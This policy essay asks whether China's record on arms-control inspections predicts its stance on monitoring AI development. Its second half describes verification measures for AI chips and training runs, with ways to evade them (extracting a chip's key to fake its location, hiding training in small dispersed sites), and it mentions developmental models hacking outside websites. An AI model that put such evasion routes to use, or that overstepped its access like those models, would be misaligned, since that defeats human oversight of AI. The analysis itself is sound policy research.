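Some Chinese scholars expected China to become more open as it grew stronger. According to Wu's 2016 chapter, Li Bin expected more openness because China's weapons were becoming harder to destroy, its companies were joining the world economy, and the internet was spreading information. Since then, China's estimated arsenal has more than doubled, and China still does not publish a total.

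Supporters of the weakness explanation can fairly reply that the United States still has far more warheads and is building new missile defenses. But there will nearly always be some new American weapon to worry about, so this reply makes the explanation hard to disprove. It seems more convincing that China came to believe in secrecy when it was weak and has been slow to revise that belief. Wu, in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, urges Beijing to learn from the regular dialogue and military transparency between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He would have less need to do so if growing strength alone changed minds.

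Habit and a closed political system probably contribute too. Since 2008, Chinese citizens have been able to request information from ministries, and each ministry is supposed to report every year on what it disclosed. The defense and state security ministries had never published such a report when Wu wrote his chapter, so they withheld information from Chinese citizens as well as foreigners. The Soviet Union was also secretive and refused on-site inspections of biological weapons when it was far stronger than China, so a government can behave this way without being weak or having China's traditions.

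Pressure over China's reputation has reduced its military secrecy only a little. In August 1995, the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security group of Asian and Pacific governments, encouraged its members to publish statements of their defense policies. China published its first arms control white paper about three months later, though Gill and Medeiros note that most of its contents were already public.

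Chinese officials may also doubt that further disclosure would help China's image, which would give them little reason to publish a warhead total. Guo Rui, a scholar whom Wu cites, found that the credit Western media gave China for openness depended on political relations and did not rise as China disclosed more. Two other Chinese scholars, Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, argue that the United States gains most when a rival refuses its demands for transparency, because it can then discredit the rival.

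The nuclear buildup is also a problem for Gallagher's explanation. In 2019, she wrote that Chinese experts saw little risk of nuclear attack as long as they were confident the United States could not neutralize China's ability to retaliate. She thought this helped explain why China had not yet built up its forces on a large scale. The expansion since then implies that this confidence fell, or that China's leaders wanted more from nuclear weapons than she thought.

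### Why China signed the test ban

The test ban decision is the best case for comparing explanations because participants have revealed more about it than about the others. Gallagher recounts that Johnston, using evidence up to the fall of 1995, predicted that China would cooperate enough to improve its image but would not accept a ban in 1996 if it held back China's weapons. China signed anyway. The reputation explanation in Johnston's later book explains the signature much better, but he wrote the book knowing what had happened, so the signature is not an independent test of that explanation.

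China was isolated over nuclear testing. In December 1995, it opposed a UN General Assembly resolution that called for a halt, and after France's last test in January 1996, it was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained about the effects of testing at Lop Nur, and President Jiang Zemin said he understood their concerns. When China announced its moratorium, it said the decision was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

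China's own rhetoric also limited its choices. It had argued for a zero-yield ban during the talks, so when the other nuclear powers moved to that position, China had to welcome the decision publicly. The Acronym Institute reports that this apparently caused some problems inside the government.

But isolation also had a financial cost. Japan suspended grant aid after China's test in May 1995 and considered cutting its much larger loans after the last test in July 1996. After China signed, the two countries began negotiating a loan package worth about $5.3 billion. It is hard to tell how much China cared about its image and how much about the money.

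According to Gill and Medeiros, the armed forces and weapons laboratories argued that China was not technically ready to stop nuclear testing. The foreign ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible power was at stake, and the leadership sided with the ministry. Concern for reputation therefore affected policy partly through internal rivalry, because the foreign ministry had a strong interest in raising it.

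Neither camp was united, however. In January 1994, Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel who served on the Geneva delegation, had already called a test ban "an inevitable development". Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that the American demand to ban all nuclear explosions was unreasonable. The foreign ministry also did not always win such disputes. When China sold about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988, senior officials overruled the ministry's attempts to modify the deal, according to a former ministry official.

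The military got six more tests before it lost the argument over testing. China carried them out in the 25 months to July 1996, at more than twice its usual pace. Gill and Medeiros think that China's early positions on inspections and peaceful nuclear explosions helped slow the talks while it finished testing. If they are right, some of China's objections to inspectors were a delaying tactic and are weak evidence of how much it feared spies. But on 1 August, three days after announcing its last test, China was still insisting on 30 votes to start an inspection, which suggests it cared about the voting rule for its own sake.

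It is also unclear how much China gave up by signing. Chinese weapons experts have said that stopping early slowed the development of new warheads, including ones small enough for several to fit on one missile. In 1999, however, the Chinese government said it had mastered the miniaturization of nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. It was denying that it had stolen American designs, so it had a motive to say this. If the claim is true, China gave up less than it seemed to, and less concern for its reputation could be enough to explain the decision.

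Gallagher emphasizes China's optimism. She argues that by 1996 its leaders thought the superpowers had largely met the conditions China set in 1982 and that nuclear weapons would matter less after the Cold War. But India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in 1999 American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and the US Senate rejected the test ban. In 2002, the United States left the treaty that limited missile defenses. If optimism had been China's main reason for accepting the ban, these events should have made it reconsider. Its continued public commitment to the testing moratorium fits concern for its reputation better, though this evidence is weaker if the American accusation about June 2020 is true.

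Sha Zukang's recollections also support reputation as the explanation. He told Heilmann that when he persuaded Beijing to back an indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, one of his arguments was that almost 100 of the 178 members were already sponsoring it. That was enough to pass it, so opposition would only have isolated China. But one would expect a diplomat to remember China's standing abroad as decisive.

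### Combining the explanations

No single explanation covers all five cases, but most of the explanations are compatible. In the most plausible combination, China limits what it will show according to how useful the information would be to the United States in a war. Within that limit, it tends to accept inspection when the rules also bind others and refusing would isolate it or deprive it of something it wants. The foreign ministry argues for joining, and better relations with Washington make the military's objections less persuasive.

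China's refusal of the second COVID-19 study does not fit this combination well, because China damaged its reputation to protect information of little military value. The sovereignty explanation covers part of the case, but fear of blame probably mattered more, and it is at most a minor part of any of the five explanations.

China's future behavior could distinguish between some of these explanations. If its forces become clearly able to survive an attack, the weakness explanation predicts that China will disclose more, while Gallagher's predicts that it will keep offering pledges instead of numbers unless American policy changes. So far, the consistency Mokry finds in China's white papers favors Gallagher's explanation, though habit would produce the same result.

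The most useful evidence is in closed Chinese archives, including the records of the leadership's decision to sign the test ban and its instructions to the negotiators in Geneva. An assessment by the weapons laboratories of what inspectors could learn at Lop Nur would be particularly helpful, because if the laboratories thought inspectors would learn little, China's fight over the voting rule probably had more to do with sovereignty or bargaining than with fear of espionage.

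Without such records, scholars depend on interviews, memoirs and published documents. *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao, 2022), written for Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, reviews mainstream Chinese thinking and practice using public sources. Diplomats and academics tend to explain themselves to foreigners more than missile officers or warhead designers do, so the available evidence probably exaggerates the importance of reputation and ideas and understates the military's influence.

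## What monitoring AI would require, and what China has said about it

No international agreement yet provides for inspecting AI development, so China has never had to decide whether to allow such inspections. Researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors would need to see. Chinese officials often speak about human control, safety testing and the UN's role, but have said very little about foreign access to Chinese computers.

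### Chips, data centers and training runs

An AI chip does huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and a data center houses thousands of these chips and supplies them with power and cooling. During a training run, which can last for months, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Afterwards the same chips can run the finished model for its users.

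Inspecting AI would therefore pose some of the same problems as inspecting fermentation tanks for biological weapons work, because the same equipment serves permitted and banned purposes. But chips, unlike microbes, do not reproduce, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so most proposals start by tracking chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how to find out where AI chips are, whether they are carrying out a large training run, and whether safety tests of a model are genuine. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. All four authors are mainly worried about catastrophic risks from AI, so they have in mind an ambitious agreement that governments might try hard to cheat on.

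| Measure | What the inspector sees | What the host gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Large buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | Little, unless it has to hand over power records |
| Chip registry | How many chips each owner has | The output of its chip factories and the size of its computing stock |
| Location verification | Roughly where each chip is | The ability to move chips secretly |
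| Data center inspection | Chips, serial numbers and cabling | The layout of the site, and perhaps who uses it |
| Devices on chips or networks | Whether activity matches what the host declared | Full control over its own hardware |
| Audits of training records | Samples of code, data and saved results | Trade secrets, unless both sides trust the place where the audit happens |

### Finding and counting the chips

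Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Cooling equipment distinguishes these data centers from ordinary buildings, but smaller ones are harder to identify.

Epoch AI, a research group, has tried to find the world's largest data centers from public sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It identified the companies that owned 15.7 million of the chips, and traced another 1.12 million to China but not to an owner. Those 1.12 million chips would fill 112 data centers of 10,000 chips each, the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, or a larger number of smaller ones that satellites might miss.

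A cheater would probably choose smaller buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, so buildings with a few thousand chips each could together carry out a training run that an agreement bans. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

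A chip registry would reduce this problem by following each new chip from the factory to its data center. Seven of the eight proposals include one. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think tracking new chips is feasible today. Their version would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

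That would be asking a lot of China. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, makes AI chips for Huawei, and the United States restricts sales of technology to both companies. Inspectors who counted SMIC's output would also learn how well China was coping with those restrictions. The registry would also miss chips already in China unless China declared them.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would show roughly where a chip is without an on-site inspection. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret digital key it holds and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server.

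Suppose a company buys a chip for a data center in Singapore and smuggles it to Beijing, about 4,500 km away. The chip would need at least about 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up. The weak point is the chip's cryptographic key, because anyone who extracts it can use another machine in Singapore to answer for the missing chip.

This method reveals much less than a visit does, but it requires the host to rely on chips that regularly report to a server someone else controls.

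### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could start visiting data centers without waiting for new technology. They would count the chips, compare the total with the host's declaration and install cameras to show that no chips leave. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections. Hosts could use managed access to cover customers' names or unusual equipment. But inspectors could not tell by looking at a chip whether it was training a banned model or answering users' questions.

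One solution is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data. If a model has a trillion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, one full set of adjustments is 2 terabytes. A page of text sent to a user is only a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the code.

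A more ambitious option is to attach a secure processor to each chip. It could compare the chip's memory with the work the host had declared and report only whether they matched. Like the sealed boxes designed for checking warheads, it would have to satisfy both a host who fears leaks and an inspector who fears tampering. It could also intervene, for example by blocking the chip from connecting to others. Four of the eight proposals include kill switches.

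Audits would check the records of what the chips had done. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which comes to 7.2 million chip-hours. If its records account for 6.9 million and a banned training run needs at least a million, the missing 300,000 are too few for such a run. This works only if the records are true, so inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If 5% of the entries were false, inspectors who reran 45 entries chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one false entry.

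Inspectors need the developer's code and data to rerun the work, and these are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data center that both countries trust, but admit that building one would be "a tall order". Safety tests of finished models could also expose secrets. Some chips have a protected area that could run a test both sides had approved without revealing either side's secrets, though it might not withstand an attack by a determined government.

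The measures that best protect secrets are mostly the least ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusion than if they waited for that research.

### What Chinese officials have proposed

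In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and making AI technology auditable, traceable and open to supervision. The initiative does not say who would do the auditing. It also stresses national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies. China already requires public chatbots to undergo a security assessment by its own regulators, so the initiative probably means that each government should supervise its own developers.

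In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and China published an action plan for global AI governance. The plan supports common safety standards and sharing information about threats. It gives at least as much attention to helping poorer countries use AI and does not propose international inspectors.

China's arms control white paper of November 2025 discusses AI mainly in its military uses. It calls for human control of weapons and for major powers to act prudently and not use AI to seek absolute military advantage. It supports international verification in other fields but does not propose any for AI. The omission may only reflect how new the subject is.

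China also prefers to discuss AI rules at the UN. In September 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. He said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

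### What Chinese scientists have signed

Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone much further. Since 2023, Chinese and Western researchers have met privately in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Chinese participants include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that AI systems should not cross, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval. They also wanted governments to require registration of models above certain thresholds. In Venice that September, they called for research into ways for countries to verify safety claims made by developers and potentially by other countries. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on specific, verifiable red lines.

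These statements are useful evidence that well-known Chinese experts can publicly support verification between countries. They also suggest that China would have people who could negotiate the technical details, as its weapons scientists could on nuclear testing. But the statements do not bind the Chinese government, and the scientists who signed them are not responsible for protecting military data centers.

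### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

China's most direct response to one of these measures came on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. The US government had blocked sales of the chip in April and had just agreed to allow them again.

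The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor, kill switch or spyware, and argued that such features would help hackers. China did not publish technical evidence that the H20 had any of these features.

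The lawmakers' plans included the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 that would have required location verification on advanced chips for export. On 23 July, the White House's AI action plan recommended exploring the idea. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The devices weren't in the chips themselves, but the report must have made China's suspicions look more reasonable.

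China's complaint combined tracking and remote shutdown, which pose very different risks. Tracking shows a foreign government roughly where a chip is. Remote shutdown could let that government disable a Chinese data center in a crisis, and any country would have good reason to refuse that. Several technical proposals include both, which makes the two hard to separate politically.

The American plans were also one-sided. They would have let Washington learn where chips were in China, or that chips had reached China illegally, without giving China any information about chips in the United States. The summons is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a mutual arrangement.

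China also had a commercial motive, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In the following weeks, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. If security had been the only concern, officials could have waited for an independent examination of the H20.

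### American chip rules up to late 2026

In December 2025, it emerged that Nvidia had built software that could report the location of its chips. Customers could choose whether to install it, which made it less threatening than a legal requirement but much less useful against smugglers.

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further limited Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, AsiaOne reported, that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a license, but that there had been few Chinese orders. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips.

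On the same day as the new limits, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She said countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive" circles, according to China News Service. Three days later, Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen without resolving their disputes over chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

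Location verification would make these export controls easier to enforce. Chinese officials are therefore likely to see it as part of an American effort to hold China back, even when its supporters present it as a tool for a safety agreement.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The Chinese and US governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States just before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

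After the summit, both governments said they would hold another exchange and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", and sets the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China respected the American wording.

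Neither text defines an incident. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), American officials had proposed alerts before the summit for AI incidents that threatened national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what would trigger an alert or what each side would have to tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that, in mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

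The most detailed Chinese account of the plans comes from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said time had been short in September and the two sides would take up specific issues in November. The account suggested three topics:

1. A shared way of classifying AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control.
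2. Rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report.
3. A wider framework in which more countries have a say.

The second topic comes closest to verification, because it includes consequences for breaking the rules. But the account included no way to discover an incident that a country had concealed. The United States can detect an unannounced missile launch on its own, but it might have no independent way to know if a model escaped its developer's control inside a Chinese data center.

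The American agenda did not include inspections either. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would help each country's developers, but it would not show either government whether the other's developers used them.

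It is doubtful whether the promised exchange took place. When a reporter asked in October when the dialogue would meet, Mao referred the question to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. But neither government seems to have announced a separate session by early December. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri 2026), an opinion article published on 24 November by the Chinese news site Caixin, had a caption that still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or held a meeting without publicizing it.

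Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). No public account of the September or November talks mentions inspecting data centers, tracking chips by mutual agreement or auditing training runs.

The United States is also an obstacle to monitoring AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. An international inspectorate would be much more intrusive than anything the US government says it would accept.

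A modest channel could still be useful. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular technical contact could also help the two sides settle definitions that any later verification would need.

### American checks on exported goods

The United States already checks some of its technology inside China. When the Commerce Department licenses the export of a sensitive product, it may ask to visit the buyer, before or after shipment, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and is using the product as promised. These visits are called end-use checks.

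Pressure for such visits grew in the 1990s, when American officials worried that China was using imported high-performance computers to design weapons. In 1997, Congress required checks on powerful computers sent to China and some other countries. China saw visits by American officials as a challenge to its sovereignty, but it wanted the computers, and the two governments reached an arrangement in June 1998, around the time of President Clinton's visit to Beijing. Under the arrangement, the Chinese trade ministry could decide whether to allow a visit and would conduct it, with American officials attending.

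Under a broader understanding reached in April 2004, American officials request a visit through China's commerce ministry, which arranges it with the company and sends its own staff along. This gives the host time to prepare. The visits are also designed for known buyers of legal exports, so they are poorly suited to finding smuggled AI chips.

China was often slow to arrange the visits, and the pandemic made the delays worse. In October 2022, the Commerce Department set deadlines. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would begin putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it could move the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from most American technology.

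China's cooperation improved quickly. By December 2022, the department had completed enough checks to remove about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List, and it removed another 27 in August 2023, shortly before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing. The easing of pandemic restrictions probably helped, but the timing suggests the threat to individual companies also mattered.

### The 2022 agreement on auditors

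American investors own shares in many Chinese companies and rely on auditors to check the accounts. Since 2002, American law has required a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, China did not allow the full inspections the board wanted. It argued that audit papers could contain state secrets and that foreign regulators had no right to investigate on Chinese territory.

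In 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that it had invented more than $300 million in sales. That December, Congress passed a law banning trading in a company's shares if the US audit oversight board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Around 200 Chinese companies faced removal from American exchanges as early as 2024.

China started to give way in April 2022, when its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials should lead such inspections. The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August. As the American board described it, the main terms were:

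- The board alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect.
- Inspectors see complete audit papers with nothing blacked out. They can only view some sensitive details, such as personal data, but can keep other information they need.
- Inspectors can interview the audit firms' staff and take testimony from them.

China's regulator emphasized that the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. Both governments could therefore call the arrangement a success, with the United States claiming full access and China claiming to have protected its sovereignty.

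China accepted American inspectors who could choose their own targets and publish embarrassing results. Between September and November 2022, more than 30 American staff inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, working in Hong Kong rather than mainland China. In December, the board said it had obtained complete access for the first time, which removed the immediate threat to the companies' listings. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined, and in November 2023 it fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million.

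Inspections under the agreement resemble an AI audit more closely than chemical inspections do, because inspectors examined confidential business records instead of equipment. But they may not have seen the most sensitive records. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of staying listed, but leaving also took them out of the inspection system before the inspectors arrived.

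## Does the arms control record predict China's answer on AI?

The argument for expecting China to refuse AI inspectors has four premises:

1. China's record follows a stable pattern. It admits inspectors when the rules bind others too, when the visits reveal little that would help the United States in a war, and when refusing would cost China something.
2. Advanced AI is more like nuclear warheads, which China hides from inspectors, than like chemical plants, which it lets them visit.
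3. The conditions that led China to accept inspections in the past are mostly absent today.
4. China's leaders will think about monitoring AI much as their predecessors thought about arms control.

If all four premises are true, China will agree to talks, pledges and hotlines on AI but keep foreigners out of its data centers. The third premise looks strongest and the second weakest, so the forecast depends more on current politics than on anything permanent about AI.

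### A pattern drawn from few cases

The obvious objection to the first premise is that scholars fitted the pattern to a handful of cases after the fact. The pattern also has a poor record as a forecast. In 1995, Johnston expected China to reject a test ban that limited its weapons development, but China signed one the next year. China had also long refused to allow full inspections of its auditors, and a forecast based on that refusal would have missed its agreement to allow them in August 2022.

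But in both cases China gave way after the consequences of refusing grew worse, as the pattern suggests. Pressure has so far not brought inspectors near Chinese warheads. The pattern therefore seems to be a fairly reliable guide to which sites China protects most, but a less reliable guide to when it will compromise on the rest.

Accepting inspectors is also different from obeying a treaty. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments poor. He led US policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, so his view deserves weight, but the public evidence is more mixed. China has hosted over 700 chemical inspections without a publicly reported violation, while the American accusations about Lop Nur and biological weapons remain unproven.

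*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) predicts that China would sign an AI agreement and cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it. Its examples of arms control cheating are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. For China, it cites trade agreements. The concern about unequal enforcement is reasonable, since no Chinese court is likely to enforce a treaty against the Communist Party's wishes, but this is a reason to want inspectors.

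They reply that inspection cannot work, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. (They say an AI model largely wrote this part of their article.) This is a good objection to policing how people use AI, but a weaker one to monitoring training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

### Warheads, chemical plants or something in between

AI, like warheads, is a subject of rivalry between states, and monitoring either could reveal secrets. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that records of chip use could show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even routine compliance reports might reveal a laboratory's schedule if an analyst combined them with data on electricity use and hiring. The United States could also store the reports and study them years later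 with better AI, so China would have to judge today what they might reveal in 2035.

In other ways AI looks more like the chemical industry. Private companies own many of the largest data centers and serve ordinary customers from them. Chips can be counted, and few companies can make them. Each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Chinese developers also publish most of their models for anyone to download, so they have less design information to protect than a warhead laboratory does.

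Neither comparison is fully convincing, because one data center can serve both civilian and military users. Daley borrows a distinction from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between how easy a technology is to see and how separate it is from civilian life. Missile silos are both visible and separate, while the fermenters used in biotechnology are neither. Large computing clusters are about as visible as silos but as mixed up with civilian life as fermenters. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) adds that a chemical inspector can check whether sarin is present, while an AI inspector might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

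China could reduce this problem by separating the two uses itself, probably by listing civilian data centers for inspection and leaving military ones off, as it does with nuclear facilities. Most sites would then be like chemical plants, and China might well accept inspectors there. But a government that wanted to hide a training run would put it in a military data center, so these inspections would be better at detecting violations by companies than by the state.

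The number of smuggled American chips in Chinese data centers is also a secret with no close parallel in arms control. Inspectors who recorded serial numbers would help Washington find the smuggling routes. China would therefore probably demand an amnesty or a count without serial numbers. A count without serial numbers would make it easier to move the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors.

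### China's smaller supply of chips

Two of the conditions under which China accepted inspections in the past are clearly missing. The United States has not offered to accept the same inspections, and China loses nothing by refusing because no government has formally asked it to admit AI inspectors.

China's shortage of computing power makes its interests harder to judge. McGuire, writing before the May 2026 summit, estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year and that its models were about eight months behind. AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Chinese leaders could see limits on AI as a way to keep China behind, which is how Beijing saw the 1963 test ban. But Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI rules because it is behind and would gain if everyone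 else slowed down.

Both could be right about different agreements. A freeze on each country's total number of chips would favor the United States, while a cap on the size of any single training run, set at a level China can already reach, would favor China. The test ban suggests a third possibility, that China would accept a limit after a final push to catch up.

These conditions could change within a few years. China agreed to the auditor inspections less than two years after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Belfield proposes something similar for AI, in which only countries that accept international monitoring could import the best chips. There is a precedent, since China accepted safeguards at some nuclear sites to get foreign technology. The offer would have been a stronger inducement in 2024, when Belfield wrote, because Beijing now discourages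 companies from buying American chips and Washington is tightening its controls. It may still be the best inducement available, because China remains so short of computing power.

A frightening accident could also change minds. McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first hotline agreement and the partial test ban within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. But even that crisis did not lead to inspections. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and the two sides left underground tests out of the treaty. An AI disaster might likewise lead to a quick ban on whatever outsiders can already observe, with inspections put off.

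### Fear of losing control

The best reason to doubt that Chinese leaders will treat AI as their predecessors treated nuclear weapons is that an AI system, unlike a warhead, might act on its own. In July 2026, models under development at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside websites. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that Beijing probably worries more about a reckless American laboratory than about its own companies. If so, China might want inspectors in American laboratories enough to accept them at home.

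One hint of this came before the September talks, when a post from China's state broadcaster said Washington should first investigate its own AI companies and "subject them to third-party audits". But China has long favored strict checks on others, so the arms control record would also predict this demand.

Chinese officials have not sounded very alarmed in public. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in mid-September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by warning against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He may have been reacting to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had also said that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States.

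Amodei later said that a global, verifiable pause including China would be worth having, though he thought it very unlikely. When a reporter asked about this on 8 December, spokeswoman Mao Ning called for prompt measures to keep AI from getting out of control and for a global framework "based on broad consensus", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Her reported answer was friendlier than Guo's, but it neither accepted nor rejected a pause and did not mention verification. The fourth premise has held up so far, though one serious incident inside China could overturn it.

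### What analysts expect

McGuire expects China to refuse for as long as it thinks it can catch up. He cites a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He proposes tightening those controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to negotiate limits on it.

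The arms control record gives this plan little support. China spent six decades facing a vastly larger American nuclear arsenal and responded by hiding its weapons and later by building more. Economic pressure did work in the auditing case, but there China could end the threat by admitting inspectors. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the AI talks, so China could not get them lifted by accepting inspections.

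MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, expect cooperation short of an agreement and consider that acceptable. They want technical experts from the two countries to meet regularly and compare how they test models. Each country would then act for its own reasons, as in the 2024 statement on keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, which neither side made conditional on the other's behavior. This forecast has been the most accurate so far, since the September summit produced a channel for AI incidents and a promise of further talks. The Center for American Progress had hoped the two sides would also define a "genuine security threat" from AI, but neither has published a definition.

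Daley is more open to a real monitoring deal, but only a narrow one. Each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other check them, but neither would face limits on what it could train. He thinks this is plausible if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would have no reason to give its rival warning.

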